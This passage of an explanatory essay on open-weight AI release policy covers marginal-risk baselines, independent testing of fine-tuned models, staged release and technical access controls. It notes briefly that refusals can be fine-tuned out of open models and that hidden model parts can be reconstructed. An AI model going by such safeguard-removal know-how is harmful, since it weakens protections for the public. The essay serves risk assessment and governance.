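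Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they give several ways comparisons with competitors can fail. A company may overestimate a rival's abilities or underestimate its safeguards. Some harms grow with the number of users, even if every model is equally capable. People can also combine two models to do something neither could do alone. And one careless company can give all the others an excuse to lower their standards at the same time. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

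A developer can download a rival's open-weight model, remove its refusals and test it directly, so the developer has much less excuse for guessing than with a closed one. But a careless open-weight release affects the baseline for longer, since nobody can withdraw it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a worse possibility, in which each company acts recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

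The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and attacks the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for taking unacceptable risks. It argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. A commenter disputes this with an example of three developers, each carrying an independent risk of 80%. If that is the risk of causing the same disaster, the total is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer could then say that it added just over three percentage points, even though disaster was nearly certain. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example strengthens the case against using marginal risk as the only test.

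Developers can avoid the problem by comparing each new model with two baselines. The first is the best existing open model, modified under the same budget, which shows how much one release adds. The second stays fixed, such as the score of people without modern AI, and shows how far scores have risen in total. If those people would score 40 on the invented test, the new model is 22 points above them, and the tenth model in the series would be 40 points above them.

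A single developer can't use a fixed baseline to work out how to bring the combined risk back down. If the existing models are already too dangerous, withholding another won't remove them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore recommends preparing to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. For open weights, this preparation would mostly mean better defences and rules that apply to every developer, since released models will remain available.

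### Who should run the tests

Developers can do the fine-tuning most easily, because they have the hardware and know how they trained the model. But they also benefit if the model passes the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in a way that outsiders could verify. A developer that can choose the attacker, the threshold and the baseline after seeing the results can justify almost any decision.

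Zhang would have developers commit in advance to attacker profiles, publish them in their safety policies, and explain in each model card how the tests matched them. An independent auditor would check both the profiles and the explanations, and a public registry would record the profiles before the results were known, as one does for randomised trials in economics. Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes develop thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They also want institutes in different countries to cooperate, because people can use downloaded weights anywhere.

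These proposals fit together fairly well. A government institute could set the budgets and thresholds, the developer could do the fine-tuning, and an auditor with full access to the weights could repeat some of it. The institute could also fine-tune the strongest existing open models at each budget and publish the scores. Every developer would then have a fair baseline without modifying its rivals' models, and OpenAI's unequal comparison would be unnecessary.

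Stating the attacker's budget might also help assign responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. Regulators could, for instance, expect a developer to have anticipated what an attacker could do with $100,000 but not with $10 million.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can still offer hosted access to a model that fails the test. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving this access to trusted partners or the public first, then publishing the weights if the developer is confident that the risk is minimal. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would make developers wait until no substantial harm had appeared over "a sufficient time period". It doesn't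 specify how long that period should be, and Z.ai waited two weeks.

Özcan and colleagues propose more permanent limits for models above a danger threshold. Approved researchers could download the weights under a scheme like the one that controls access to UK Biobank medical data. Others could experiment online without receiving the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would instead sort access by purpose, with tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work, and would make users in the upper two tiers traceable. Both approaches preserve some control, but a single approved user can undo it by leaking the weights.

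Technical methods for limiting access to a model are still immature. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's server, locking the model to particular hardware, and encrypting it so that users depend on the developer to process their requests. Attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while the leading models are thousands of times larger.

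Hosted fine-tuning may be the most useful intermediate stage. Users can modify the model, but the developer keeps the weights and can monitor what users do. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this as a step towards open release would usually not want to block harmful training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. For a model close to the danger threshold, allowing such data would be safe only with vetted testers and close monitoring. The developer would learn how much money and skill people needed to make the model more dangerous, and could use that measurement instead of an assumed budget when deciding whether to publish the weights.
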